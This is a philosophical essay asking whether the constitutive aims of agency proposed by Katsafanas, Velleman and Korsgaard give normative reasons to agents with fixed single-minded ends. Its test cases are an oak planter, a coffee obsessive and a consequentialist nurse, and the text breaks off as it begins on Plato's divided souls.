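# Do the constitutive aims of agency give reasons to agents with other fixed commitments?

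## What a constitutive aim is, and how it might give every agent reasons

Constitutivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which some normative reasons or requirements rest on what makes something an agent or an action, and so apply to anyone who acts. On one version, every action has a certain aim, such as understanding oneself or governing oneself, and this aim gives every agent reasons whatever else the agent wants. The main rival is instrumentalism, the view that all of an agent's reasons derive from what would serve the agent's ends or desires. Instrumentalists can agree that someone who wants to understand herself has a reason to keep a diary. They disagree with constitutivists about whether the aim of self-understanding also gives reasons to someone who doesn't want to understand herself and never will.

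### Reasons and ends

The word "reason" can mean a motive, which explains why someone acted, or a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Suppose Ana leaves a party at ten because she thinks her babysitter has to go home. That belief is her motive. But if the babysitter was happy to stay until midnight, nothing about the babysitter counted in favour of leaving. Instrumentalists and constitutivists disagree about normative reasons. Most normative reasons are pro tanto, which means that they have some weight but other reasons can outweigh them. A promise to meet a friend is still a reason to go even when a child's fever is a better reason to stay at home.

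A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental end is something she wants for what it leads to. Someone might want overtime pay in order to buy a boat, want the boat in order to sail, and want to sail for no further reason. For an instrumentalist, the desire to sail justifies wanting the boat and the pay, and justification stops there. On this view, the sailor can be wrong about which boat to buy, but she has a reason to care about something other than sailing only if caring about it would serve an end she already has.

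In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) calls a view of this kind "internalism". On this view, an agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would promote a desire or aim that she has, or would have after procedurally rational deliberation (roughly, deliberation without mistakes that doesn't presuppose that any particular end is worth having). This looks obviously right about a great many of the reasons people have. For example, if Allen has a reason to go to the cinema and Betty doesn't, the explanation is that Allen wants to see the film and Betty doesn't.

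In Katsafanas's next example, Allen wants to murder his uncle for revenge and for the inheritance. He has no qualms about hurting people, and he is sure that nobody will catch him. None of his motives counts against the murder, yet most people want to say that he has a reason not to commit it. Someone who says that some reasons don't depend on anyone's motives has to explain how such a reason could move Allen and what sort of fact it would be. Constitutivists who appeal to aims try to avoid both difficulties by keeping the link between reasons and aims and looking for an aim that Allen must have whenever he acts.

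### What chess players have to aim at

The standard illustration is chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around in accordance with the rules, but makes no effort at all towards checkmate or even a draw, is not really playing chess, however legal the moves. Katsafanas generalises from this to a two-part definition. A kind of activity or attitude, A, constitutively aims at a goal, G, if and only if:

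- (i) every instance of A aims at G, and
- (ii) aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of A.

Clause (ii) already implies (i), as Katsafanas points out. If aiming at checkmate is part of what makes something chess-playing, then all chess-playing has that aim. He keeps both clauses for clarity, and adds that (i) matters to the constitutivist, who needs the aim to be present in every instance of the activity.

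Something that accompanies every action is not necessarily a constitutive aim of action. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, observes that every human action presumably uses some energy. It doesn't follow that using energy makes it an action, or even that anyone aims to use energy. So a philosopher who finds something that accompanies every action still has to show that agents aim at it and that their aiming at it makes what they do an action.

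Saying that action "aims" at something is also shorthand. Singh notes in *What's in an Aim?* that if an aim is a motivational state, it belongs to an agent. Actions have no motivational states, so "action aims at G" must mean that whoever acts aims at G in acting.

An obvious objection is that people sometimes play chess to lose, as a father might against his six-year-old, and it would be odd to say that he isn't playing chess. Katsafanas doesn't deny that he is. He says the father is playing a variant of chess, or a more complicated version of it, in which an additional aim modifies or overrules the aim of checkmate. He compares the case to describing someone at a job interview as talking, which is true but leaves out the further aims that shape what she is doing.

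If the father's wish to lose has completely overruled the aim of checkmate, though, it is hard to see how he still has that aim, as clause (i) requires. Calling his game a variant saves the definition, but it also suggests that one can escape a constitutive aim by switching to a variant of the activity. David Enoch's objection to constitutivism, about beings who are almost agents, has the same form.

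The milder cases are much easier to accept. A player sees a checkmate in two moves but passes it up because she is enjoying the game and wants to try a new strategy. She is still playing chess. Her other aims can change how she pursues checkmate, as long as she still makes some effort towards it. An agent can therefore have a constitutive aim alongside any number of other aims, and can put those first on a given move. The constitutive aim also doesn't have to be a final end. A hustler who plays only for money aims at checkmate purely as a means, and he is playing chess as much as anyone else.

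### From having an aim to having a reason

To get from this description to reasons, Katsafanas relies on a principle he calls Success: whenever X aims at G, G is a standard of success for X and thereby gives rise to normative reasons. The player therefore has a reason to move the rook if doing so would bring checkmate closer, and a reason to leave it where it is if moving it would put checkmate at risk.

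Success applies to every aim, including trivial ones. In *Constitutivism*, Katsafanas gives the example of Nolan, who aims at eating cake, and Franny, who doesn't. Other things being equal, Nolan has a reason to eat cake that Franny lacks. The aim of checkmate gives reasons in the same way. But a chess player who abandons it has stopped playing, whereas she can abandon the aim of enjoying herself, or of trying out a new strategy, and carry on with the game. She is free to stop playing, but if action itself had a constitutive aim, she could only be rid of that aim by ceasing to act, for instance by falling asleep, and then she would have no actions for ethics to guide. On this account, the aim gives reasons because it is an aim, and those reasons apply to everyone because nobody who acts can escape it.

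Success combines two claims. The first is that if X aims at G, then G is a standard of success for X. An earlier wording of Success, from Katsafanas's 2013 book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, includes only this claim, as quoted in Robertson's *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* (2017). The second, which the book adds as a further assumption, is that anyone with an aim has a pro tanto reason to fulfil it.

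Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, explains why the difference between a standard and a reason matters. If I aim to throw a ball of paper into the bin, I succeed if it lands in the bin and fail if it lands on the floor. That is true by definition, because "success" here just means achieving one's aim. But this doesn't settle whether I have any reason to throw paper into bins. Silverstein makes a similar point about knives. A knife made of cotton is a terrible knife, but that alone doesn't give a knife-maker a reason to use steel. The knife-maker has a reason when somebody needs something that cuts. So an aim sets a standard by definition, but the further claim that the standard gives someone a reason is substantive and can be denied.

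Some philosophers deny Success, and Katsafanas discusses an example that shows why. Suppose that terrorism, by definition, aims at a political goal through mass civilian casualties. Success then implies that a terrorist has a reason to plant a bomb in a crowded place. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can weaken the principle in one of two ways.

One view is that the aim of an activity gives someone reasons only if she already has a reason to do it. This is awkward for constitutivists, since an agent would then need a reason to act at all before the aim of action could give her any. Katsafanas answers that action is a special case because nobody can avoid acting, so it is unclear what someone would be asking if she asked for a reason to act.

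The other way is to replace the reason with a requirement of rationality to either give up the aim or take the necessary and available means to it. The terrorist can then comply by giving up terrorism. Katsafanas thinks constitutivists can accept this version, because nobody can give up an aim that belongs to action as such, so agents can comply only by taking the means. That seems right, but it establishes a requirement of rationality rather than the reason constitutivists promised, and he accepts that they would then have to explain how the two are connected.

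### The general argument

With the chess removed, the argument goes like this:

1. Every action has aim G. Whoever acts aims, in acting, at G.
2. An aim sets a standard of success. An action that aims at G is successful, in that respect, if it achieves G.
3. That standard gives the agent normative reasons to do what would meet it.
4. So every agent has reasons to pursue G, whatever else the agent wants.

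Four questions about this argument are worth separating, because an imagined agent may raise a problem for it on one question but not on the others.

*Is the aim really present in all action?* Action has no rulebook like the one that fixes what counts as winning in chess, and it includes robbing a shop, brushing one's teeth and writing a philosophy paper, which don't obviously share a goal. Katsafanas warns his fellow constitutivists against building the norm they want into the definition of action. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, it follows that all drivers have reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes the laws. People plainly can drive without caring about them. Someone who starts with a thin notion of action that everybody accepts, and later switches to a richer one that contains the desired norm, makes the same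 mistake less visibly. Huddleston proposes a very thin definition, on which an action is purposive behaviour that aims at some goal or other, where the goal guides the agent and the agent in some way represents it. He asks why anyone should need more than that. It is a fair question, and constitutivists need to answer it to defend premise 1.

*Does the aim set a standard?* I said that this step needs no further argument, but the details can still go wrong. It must be possible to act and miss the standard, or no action could be bad. Katsafanas allows for this by saying that aiming at G makes something an action, while achieving G makes it a good one. An agent may also want only a limited amount of G. A person can aim to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with popular histories, so the fact that every agent aims at some G doesn't show that more G is always better by the agent's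 own standard.

Huddleston has a more basic worry about the chess example. Constitutivists explain the standard for action by the agent's aim, but in chess the standard seems to explain the aim. A convention makes checkmate the winning position, and people then aim at it because it wins. If action worked like that, its standard would need some source other than the agent's aim. Perhaps this only shows that chess is a poor model for action, which has no rulebook. But then chess supports the theory less than its popularity as an example suggests.

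The contested half of Success is whether the standard gives the agent a reason. Showing that everyone has the aim does not help answer this. As Singh puts it, universality explains why a standard applies to all agents rather than only to some, but not why it has authority for any of them.

The argument doesn't establish how much the reason weighs against the agent's other ends. Katsafanas himself allows that constitutivism might, in principle, yield only weak reasons that other reasons always override. For example, a chess player who notices that her house is on fire still has a reason to move her rook, but her reason to leave overrides it. Huddleston adds that if the reasons are merely pro tanto, then what an agent has most reason to do depends on reasons that the constitutive aim doesn't explain.

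### Principles in place of aims

Some constitutivists appeal to a constitutive principle instead of an aim. A constitutive principle is a rule that must govern something for it to count as an instance of its kind. Chess also has such principles, such as the rule that rooks move in straight lines. Nobody plays chess in order to move rooks in straight lines, but a game that this rule didn't govern wouldn't be chess. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known constitutivist of this sort, holds that the constitutive principle of action is Kant's categorical imperative, which tells agents to act only on principles they could will as a law for everyone.

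An aim is a psychological fact, so one needs something like Success to get from it to a reason. A principle already specifies what the agent should do, so, as Katsafanas notes, no second step is necessary. But the first step is much harder, because one has to show that a normative principle governs every action, including the thief's. "Govern" also has to mean something weaker than "the agent complies", or nobody could ever break the principle.

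### Agents who will not come round

A fixed commitment is an end that an agent cannot give up, or would not give up after any amount of consistent reflection. Human beings may have something close to this. In *Philosophy of Devotion*, Katsafanas (2023) argues that devotion to sacred values typically involves "dialectically invulnerable" commitments, which no rational consideration can disrupt. *Identification, Alienation, and Devotion* (2025), a commentary on the book, describes these commitments as persisting even when reflection reveals them to be unjustified. On the philosopher Richard Moran's account, that kind of persistence is a sign that the attitude is not fully the person's own. The purest kind of fixed commitment is different, because the agent reflects without making a mistake, finds no inconsistency, and still wants exactly what she wanted before.

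A single-value maximiser is an agent whose only final end is to bring about as much as possible of one thing. One example is a woman whose only final end, which is fixed, is that there be as many oak trees as possible. Suppose that the constitutive aim of action is self-understanding, and that if she spent an afternoon reflecting on her life, there would be ten fewer oaks. Does she have any reason to spend the afternoon that way?

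The case would prove very little if it were about an ordinary person. He might come to care about understanding himself, perhaps after the deliberation mentioned in Katsafanas's formula for internalism, and then an instrumentalist could explain his reason as easily as a constitutivist could. This could happen even if he had a fixed commitment, because someone can keep one end for ever and still acquire others. The planter, however, has no other final end and will never get one. It also matters that she plants fewer oaks if she spends the afternoon reflecting. If reflection made her a better forester, both sides would agree that she had a reason to reflect, and the case wouldn't discriminate between them. When reflection only hinders her planting, an instrumentalist who accepts this description of her has to say that she has no reason to reflect. If she does have a reason, it comes from her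 being an agent.

Even then, it is not clear that she should put down the spade. By Success, her aim of growing oaks gives her reasons in the same way as the constitutive aim does. For most people, the constitutive aim at least stands out as the one they can't drop, but she can't drop her aim of growing oaks either.

Huddleston imagines a whole population becoming rather like her. Powerful and misguided economists spray a potion into the atmosphere, and from then on everyone aims in every action to satisfy their own preferences as fully as possible. The new aim is inescapable, yet he doubts that it has much normative significance. A constitutivist can point out that people were acting before the potion, so the new aim can't be what makes their behaviour action. This is a good reason to deny that the aim is constitutive, but it doesn't show that a constitutive aim would have any more normative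 significance.

The planter also makes premise 1 harder to defend. She is described as having one final end, but the constitutivist says she has a further aim whenever she acts. Both can be true if she pursues the further aim only as a means to oaks, as the hustler pursues checkmate only as a means, but then that aim would not support spending an afternoon in a way that leaves her with fewer oaks. Otherwise the constitutivist has to say either that the description leaves out that she has been trying to understand herself all along, or that a creature who wanted nothing but oaks would not be acting when she planted one.

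## Someone who must make sense of what he does: Velleman and Katsafanas

The oak planter seemed unable to have a constitutive aim, because oaks were the only thing she wanted for their own sake. On David Velleman's theory of action, she could have one anyway. He thinks that everyone who acts is trying to make sense of what they are doing, and that this aim concerns how they pursue their other ends. Katsafanas explains the theory with the example of a man who wants a cup of coffee. The man could walk to the kitchen and either pour himself a cup or tip the whole pot down the sink.

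### From a cup of coffee to a reason

Velleman begins with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. Someone watching the man might infer from the empty mug in his hand that he is going to get coffee, but the man knows this without having to infer it.

Velleman thinks the best explanation is that the man wants to know what he is doing, and satisfies this desire by forming self-fulfilling expectations. The man knows that he would like some coffee, so he would understand what he was doing if he poured a cup, but not if he tipped the pot down the sink. His desire to know what he is doing therefore inclines him to pour a cup. Once he expects to pour it, he has a further motive to do so, because otherwise he would be wrong about what he was doing. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical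 Reason*, Velleman (2004) says that an agent makes sure he knows what he is doing by not doing anything until he knows that he is going to do it.

Suppose that every intentional action comes about in this way, and that this is what makes it intentional. Then self-understanding is the constitutive aim of action. By the Success principle, the man has a reason to do what he would understand himself doing. His liking for coffee is a reason to pour a cup because it would explain his pouring one.

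What a man does "makes sense" here if he can explain it by his motives, habits and circumstances, even if it isn't sensible or good. Velleman gives the example of a shopper who realises that he doesn't need new shoes. This is a reason against buying them, because it makes it harder for him to see why he is shopping for shoes. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had asked why, on this theory, a victim's screams don't give a torturer a reason to continue, since he learns from them exactly what he is doing. Velleman replies that the torturer learns only what effect he is having, whereas a reason has to help explain why he is doing it. That answers Dancy's question, but a torturer who enjoys causing pain can still explain why he is doing it.

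### Is everyone trying to make sense?

Hazlett (2009), in a review of Velleman's book *How We Get Along*, describes biting into a bagel with cream cheese and bacon. Eating it made psychological sense, since he was hungry. But he says he just wanted the bagel and denies that he was trying to do something that made sense.

Velleman doesn't think that anyone eats bagels in order to understand himself. He compares self-understanding to efficiency, which one can pursue only by pursuing something else and trying to do it efficiently. Such an aim is easiest to notice when something goes wrong. In a symposium on the book, published as *Special Issue VII* of *Abstracta* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues 2014), Velleman describes someone who finds himself sobbing. If he can't think what he is crying about, his tears will taper off, but if he knows, he may settle down and have a good cry. On this account,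 Hazlett would have noticed the aim if he had found himself eating when he wasn't hungry.

Velleman also appeals to social psychology. When experimenters induce people to attribute an emotion to themselves, those people tend to show that emotion. He thinks these processes are largely unconscious, so the fact that Hazlett was unaware of any such aim is weak evidence that he lacked it. But the experiments studied human beings, so they support only the claim that people can't help trying to understand themselves. Velleman needs the stronger claim that nobody could be an agent without trying to.

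In the same symposium, Phil Clark argues that Velleman's theory doesn't establish the stronger claim even if its account of action is right. Everyone who searches is trying to find something, but they needn't all be trying to find the same thing. Similarly, Clark says, a man making shrimp Alfredo may be trying to understand only that action. Each action would then have its own aim, and agents might have no aim in common.

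Velleman replies that this leaves out choice. While the man is still deciding between the cup and the sink, he doesn't yet have an aim specific to pouring a cup, only the general aim of doing whichever makes more sense. This is a good reply if people choose by asking what would make sense. But a single-value maximiser can instead ask which option would produce more of the one thing he wants, and it isn't obvious why he would need a second test. Velleman would then have to claim that only a desire for self-knowledge explains how the maximiser knows what he is doing. An instrumentalist can reply that the maximiser knows because he has decided to do it, whether or not he cares about knowing. Velleman can answer that deciding is forming a self-fulfilling expectation, but then he is relying on the theory he set out to support. So it is plausible that human beings aim to make sense of what they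 do, but much less certain that every possible agent does.

### An obsession that makes perfect sense

Suppose the man's one final end is to drink as much coffee as possible in his lifetime, and no amount of reflection would change this. His sister is getting married at a hotel that serves only tea, so he stays home to drink coffee. This makes sense given what he wants. If he went to the wedding, he would be unable to explain what he was doing there. On Velleman's theory, this is a reason for him not to go.

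The coffee drinker may even do better by Velleman's standard than most people. Velleman holds that the better reason is the one that gives the agent a better grasp of what he is doing. The coffee drinker can explain nearly everything he does in one sentence, whereas someone torn between his sister and a deadline may struggle to explain whichever choice he makes.

Clark raises the general worry that even if all agents want to understand themselves, what makes sense for each of them may always depend on desires they merely happen to have. Pouring the pot of coffee down the sink is baffling if a man wants coffee, but it makes sense if he is trying to give it up. So every agent could have a reason to do what makes sense without there being any particular thing that every agent has a reason to do. In that case, the aim of self-understanding would not count against any consistent obsession.

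Velleman's account of how the aim works makes this worry worse. Ferrero (2008) explains in *What good is a diachronic will?* that, on Velleman's view, an intention only tips the balance between things the agent already has enough motive to do. This matters a good deal for most people, because they want many things at once. The coffee drinker wants only one thing, so an intention would mostly help him choose between equally good ways of getting coffee.

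The aim does give him some reason to be honest with himself. Suppose he believes that he visits a friend for the company, but he actually goes for the friend's espresso machine. He doesn't understand what he is doing, and by Velleman's standard this is a failure, even if admitting the truth would get him less coffee. An instrumentalist would deny that he has any reason to admit it. The two views differ only slightly here, because he can correct his story about himself and go on wanting nothing but coffee.

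He also doesn't have to look for mistakes of this kind. Velleman says in his reply to Clark that a rational agent doesn't try to do as many intelligible things as he can, just as a rational believer doesn't try to collect true beliefs. The agent aims to do things only if they make sense, and he also needs some other motive for doing them. This seems to settle the case of the oak planter. She has no other motive for spending an afternoon on reflection, so on Velleman's theory she has no reason to stop planting to do it.

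Katsafanas argues that Velleman is not entitled to a more demanding aim, because Velleman's argument shows at most that every agent wants some knowledge of what he is doing, not that he wants as much as possible. The coffee drinker already has some when he thinks "I'm pouring a cup because I want coffee".

### Making sense to other people

Velleman answers the worry about thinness by saying that people don't make sense of themselves on their own. In *How We Get Along* he compares them to improvising actors, each of whom plays himself and has to do what would make sense coming from him. An actor can improvise more easily when the others can follow him. If the coffee drinker queues, orders and pays in a café, he and everyone else know what is going on. If he leans over the counter and drinks from the jug, the others won't know how to respond to him, and he won't know what to make of them.

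As Hazlett sets out Velleman's argument, people's understanding of themselves is simpler and more reliable when they deal honestly with others and are intelligible to them too. They therefore have a reason to take part in shared routines, which Velleman calls scenarios. He argues that this puts pressure on their whole way of life to become more universal, transparent and mutual, and so more like a morality. In *How We Get Along*, Velleman calls practical reasoning "pro-moral" but says it doesn't require anyone to act morally.

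The café is a poor test of this, because an instrumentalist would also advise the coffee drinker to queue, since he would get less coffee if the staff banned him. A better test is a theft that would get him more coffee and that nobody would ever discover. He would understand the theft perfectly well, and nobody else would know about it to be puzzled. Velleman could say that keeping the secret would make the drinker's dealings with other people harder to manage. That may be true, but it matters less the less he deals with them, and a hermit who grew his own coffee would hardly feel the pressure.

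Clark suggests that the need to make sense of what they do might, over time, give people new desires that favour acting morally. But an instrumentalist can accept this, since the new reasons would come from the new desires. And this process wouldn't work on the coffee drinker, because his end is fixed.

Making sense to other people doesn't always favour acting well either. In a town full of people like the coffee drinker, nobody would need to explain missing a wedding. Velleman thinks that if people can't make honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles, they shouldn't give those roles up. Hazlett points out that, by the same reasoning, a committed racist shouldn't share a drinking fountain with the people she despises if she could make no sense of herself doing so. Velleman accepts much of this variation. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), he argues that different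 communities can be subject to incompatible moralities because their local customs are rationally binding, though he thinks these moralities are variations on the same themes.

### Katsafanas and the harder cup

Katsafanas wants an aim with more content. He thinks action has two constitutive aims, and calls the first agential activity. An agent is active in what he does if he approves of it and would still approve if he knew more about the motives behind it. Someone who deliberately snubs an acquaintance is active in this sense, but someone whose unrecognised anxiety leads him to avoid her may not be. The coffee drinker easily meets this standard, because his commitment would survive any amount of reflection, and so he would still approve of his trips to the kitchen however much he learned about why he makes them. Katsafanas agrees that this aim has very little content on its own.

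The second aim is to meet and overcome resistance. Katsafanas draws it from Friedrich Nietzsche's account of drives, and thinks that this is what Nietzsche meant by "the will to power". The derivation goes roughly like this:

1. Drives motivate our actions.
2. A drive aims at a characteristic activity, and its object is only an occasion for that activity. The sex drive, for example, aims at sexual activity and may take a particular person as its object for a while.
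3. Getting the object therefore doesn't satisfy the drive for good. Someone with the drive keeps looking for new objects.
4. In looking for new objects, he is looking for new resistance to overcome.
5. So whoever acts from a drive aims at meeting and overcoming resistance.

Katsafanas means resistance that belongs to the activity itself. For example, he says that he aims to write his chapter in a way that creates difficulties for him to overcome. He isn't claiming to want unrelated obstacles, such as a broken chair.

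This aim, unlike Velleman's, would give the coffee drinker a reason that he doesn't already have. Suppose he can get the most coffee by keeping a machine next to his bed and having someone deliver the pods. He could instead grow, roast and grind his own beans, which would be far more difficult and leave him with fewer cups. An instrumentalist would say that he has no reason to grow beans. On Katsafanas's theory he has a pro tanto reason to, because growing beans would give him more resistance to overcome. Katsafanas also rejects values that conflict with the aim. If the coffee drinker valued ease for its own sake, then on this theory he should give up that value.

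But the reason may not count for much. Katsafanas says that it is only pro tanto, and the coffee drinker's one overriding end gives him a reason to keep the machine. The theory doesn't settle which reason is stronger. The aim also doesn't require him to care about anything besides coffee, since he could satisfy it by getting his coffee in more difficult ways, such as breaking into well-guarded roasteries. Huddleston raises a similar problem in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, with a murderer who plans a series of killings for the challenge of avoiding detection. Katsafanas can say that most people have stronger reasons not to do this, though those reasons would have to come from somewhere other than the constitutive aim. But an agent with only one end may not have any other reasons. If his end and the constitutive aim both favour the burglary, the theory gives him no reason against it.

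The more common complaint is that people don't have this aim. A reviewer of *The Nietzschean Self*, a later book by Katsafanas, called the idea that all human action aims at overcoming resistance "rather incredible". Huddleston describes an ordinary morning. He is very short-sighted, so he leaves his glasses in the same place every night because he doesn't want finding them to be a challenge. When he makes coffee, he doesn't hope that the machine will be broken so that he can fix it. He does want resistance when he uses a rowing machine or plays squash, as he may later in the day. But he thinks it would be a mistake to generalise from squash to everything else, including sitting on a porch with a glass of iced tea.

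Katsafanas can reply that these small actions are parts of larger ones. Huddleston needs coffee to function, and he needs to function to take on philosophical puzzles later that day. Huddleston answers that the more distant this connection is, the less plausible it is that drinking the coffee counts as an action because he aims at resistance. He also thinks people who want power often want the ability to get things done, or the experience of having succeeded, and merely put up with the obstacles. A pilot may have to fly through clouds to reach her destination, but flying through them isn't her aim.

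This seems to me the weak point in the derivation. Step 3 may well be true of drives, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. Someone who keeps looking for new things to do will keep meeting resistance, but he doesn't have to be looking for it.

Another difficulty is that the coffee drinker may not have drives at all. He resembles someone with a drive in that no cup of coffee is ever enough. But he wants a result, as many cups as possible, and would happily skip any activity he didn't need to get it. Katsafanas supports his theory partly with evidence about human motivation, so it may not cover an agent like this. To extend it, Katsafanas would have to say that someone without drives couldn't act, but the coffee drinker seems to be acting when he switches on the machine.

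In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas (2013) says that a theory of this kind needs a conception of action that is minimal enough to be plausible but substantial enough to yield robust norms. Velleman's aim meets the first requirement better, since it is at least plausible that people generally try to make sense of what they do. Katsafanas's aim meets the second better, because it would give the coffee drinker a reason to leave the easy route, but it is much harder to believe that everyone has it.

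### If the aim is not a goal

Both theories treat a constitutive aim as a goal that the agent wants to achieve. Singh thinks this is a mistake, and one of his arguments concerns belief. When people ask themselves whether to believe that it is raining, they settle the matter by asking whether it is raining, and only evidence counts. Singh argues that a disposition to get at the truth can't explain this. If the disposition were strong enough to explain why only evidence counts, it should also prevent wishful thinking, which does happen. A disposition weak enough to allow wishful thinking wouldn't explain why people can't treat the pleasantness of a belief as evidence for it. Velleman originally said that belief aims at truth in just the way that action aims at self-knowledge, but he came to reject the goal account of belief because of arguments by the philosopher Nishi Shah.

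Singh proposes that the aim is a commitment. To believe that it is raining is to represent this as true and to commit oneself to its truth. In doing so, one wills that the belief be correct only if it is raining, and that evidence about the rain count as a reason. Singh takes this idea of commitment from Ruth Chang, who holds that people can create reasons by an act of will, for example by committing themselves to another person. He thinks that action works in a similar way, and that agents commit themselves to intelligibility.

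If self-understanding is one of the coffee drinker's goals, he can say that he wants coffee more. That answer fails if deliberating itself commits him to self-understanding. Similarly, someone who believes that he will win the lottery because the thought cheers him up has a faulty belief, however much he values being cheerful. The proposal would also allow the oak planter to have only one final end and still be subject to a standard that doesn't come from that end. And it avoids Clark's objection about searchers, because each piece of deliberation brings its own commitment and agents don't need to share a general motive.

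It doesn't make the standard any more demanding, though. Singh agrees with Velleman that the standard for action is intelligibility, and says that fitting means to ends is a paradigmatic way for an action to be intelligible. The coffee drinker fits means to ends all day. Singh acknowledges that he hasn't explained how to derive the right substantive norms for action from intelligibility. His use of Chang's idea may even help the coffee drinker, because she thinks that people can also create reasons by committing themselves to personal projects. If the coffee drinker has committed himself to coffee in this way, his obsession gives him reasons that come from his will, just as the standard of intelligibility does.

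## An agent unified around one good: Korsgaard and the consequentialist

Velleman and Katsafanas both look for an aim that everyone who acts must have. Christine Korsgaard asks instead what makes a movement someone's action and not just something that happens in her body. She answers that an action has to come from the person as a whole. She argues that only someone who follows certain principles is unified in this way, so anyone who acts must follow them at least to some degree.

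Nora, a nurse, has organised her life around the total well-being of everyone her actions affect. She gave up the violin for nursing because nursing does more good, and she decides how long to sleep and which friends to see on the same basis. She is a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by how good their overall results are. Nora isn't torn between impulses and always knows what to aim at. If agency requires unity, she seems to have it already, and so does the oak planter. But Korsgaard rejects principles that require maximising something, and thinks a person ruled by a single desire is the least unified kind of agent.

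### Acting as a whole

Korsgaard (2022), in *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant*, the Spanish translation of a 1999 paper, argues that the common picture of reason and passion as two forces fighting for control of a person leaves out the person. If what she does is merely the outcome of the fight, it is hard to see how her actions differ from her blushes. Adding that she chooses between the two forces doesn't help, because she would need a principle to choose by, and if she is neither her reason nor her passions, it isn't clear where she would get one.

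Korsgaard prefers the picture in Plato's *Republic*, in which a soul has a constitution, as a city does. In a city, the people ask for roads, the rulers decide whether to build them, and officials carry out the decision. In a person, appetite proposes an action, reason decides whether to take it, and spirit (the part of the soul that feels anger and indignation) carries out the decision. So when a thirsty woman drinks, she has agreed to drink and not just given way to her thirst, even if she never had anything against drinking.

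*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011) illustrates the idea with Canada. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because its constitution authorises the minister to speak for the country as a whole.

Korsgaard's argument turns next to choice. Suppose Nora wants both to go home and to stay with a frightened patient. She has a principle that favours staying, so she stays. If the principle were just a third force inside her that happened to push the same way as one of her desires, she would be a spectator of her own decision. Korsgaard concludes that Nora has to identify with the principle she chooses by in order to regard the choice as hers.

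In *Self-constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) connects this to two principles from Kant. To act, she says, is to make oneself the cause of some end. To be a *cause* of the end, one must act effectively by taking means to it, as the hypothetical imperative requires. For *oneself* to be the cause, the action must be one's own and not the work of a mere force within one, and Korsgaard thinks this requires following the categorical imperative.

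The categorical imperative is less demanding here than it sounds. It requires people to act only on maxims they can will as universal laws, where a maxim states an act and its purpose, such as "I'll cycle to the hospital to be there by six". Garnett explains that willing this universally means regarding cycling as worth doing for that purpose in all relevantly similar circumstances. This is close to a requirement that people act on what they take to be reasons, and it doesn't yet settle how they should treat each other.

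### Willing for one occasion only

Korsgaard supports the categorical imperative by arguing that to act at all, a person must will maxims that apply to more than one occasion, as the imperative requires. She calls the alternative, willing a maxim for exactly one occasion with no implications for any other, "particularistic willing". Suppose that Nora takes the bus because she feels like it, but doesn't think that this would be a reason to take the bus on another day, even one exactly like today. Korsgaard argues that there would then be nothing to Nora apart from the desire she is acting on, and a moment later nothing apart from the next desire. Nora would be a heap of unrelated impulses, with nobody there to do the willing.

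Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, points out that Korsgaard distinguishes universality from generality, so a universal maxim can be specific. Nora's maxim can take account of the weather, her sore knee and the state of the roads. It can also be provisional, meaning she will revise it if she meets a case she hadn't thought of.

Garnett doubts that particularistic willing is impossible. He takes an example from Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, but she sides with her desire to keep this child. It would be strange to say that she didn't act, even though she doesn't wish that other mothers would act on similar desires, or that she would do so herself with a future child.

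Korsgaard might answer that the mother is identifying with a desire, and that she could always step back from it and ask whether to endorse it. But, as Garnett says, people can also step back from their principles. If the possibility of further reflection shows that a desire isn't really the agent, it shows the same about a principle. Korsgaard has said elsewhere that the regress stops at principles that are constitutive of rational activity, but the argument against particularistic willing is supposed to establish that such principles exist, so she can't assume them in that argument.

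Frankfurt's mother is a problem for Korsgaard, but not for Nora. Nora and the oak planter each follow one principle on every occasion, and as Cummiskey observes, there is no reason to think that consequentialism requires particularistic willing. Korsgaard allows that a man whose maxim is to do whatever he feels like, just because he feels like it, has adopted a universal principle. If he can satisfy the categorical imperative, a maximiser presumably can too.

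### Reasons that others can share

Korsgaard knows that the categorical imperative, understood in this way, is not yet morality. She reserves the name "moral law" for a stricter requirement, which rules out any maxim that rational beings couldn't all follow at once and still cooperate successfully. To show why universality isn't enough, she imagines two people who want the same object. One thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. By universalising, he concludes that the other has a reason to shoot him too, but he can accept this and try to shoot first.

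According to Korsgaard, he lacks a conception of reasons as public, so that one person's reasons have force for others. She argues that people need public reasons even to stay unified over time. Her example is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who intends to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to become conservative with age, so he signs a contract now to give the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard says that he treats his future reasons as obstacles rather than as reasons, and is therefore at war with himself.

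Garnett gives two replies. First, an entirely virtuous person who learns that she will suffer a moral collapse might have a duty to take precautions against her future self. So conflict between one's present and future selves can't always be a sign that one lacks public reasons. Second, the nobleman could regard his future conduct as irrational without having any public reasons. Suppose he believes, out of feudal pride, that each nobleman should give his own land to his own serfs. This reason is private, but it applies to him at sixty as much as at twenty.

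The oak planter makes the difficulty worse. Her end is fixed, so at sixty she will want what she wants now. She can rely on her older self to look after the saplings, and that older self will be glad of what she did. She has as much unity over time as anyone could require, and she didn't get it by giving weight to other people's reasons. Korsgaard can reply that the planter would turn against her future self if she expected a head injury to leave her preferring elms, but a virtuous person who expected a moral collapse would do the same.

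### Why the tyrant counts as divided

Korsgaard takes her account of defective agents from Plato, who describes several kinds of badly governed soul. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer 2017) summarises them: one soul is governed by honour, another by prudence, the "democratic" soul by wantonness, and the tyrant's by obsession. The well-governed, aristocratic soul follows justice.

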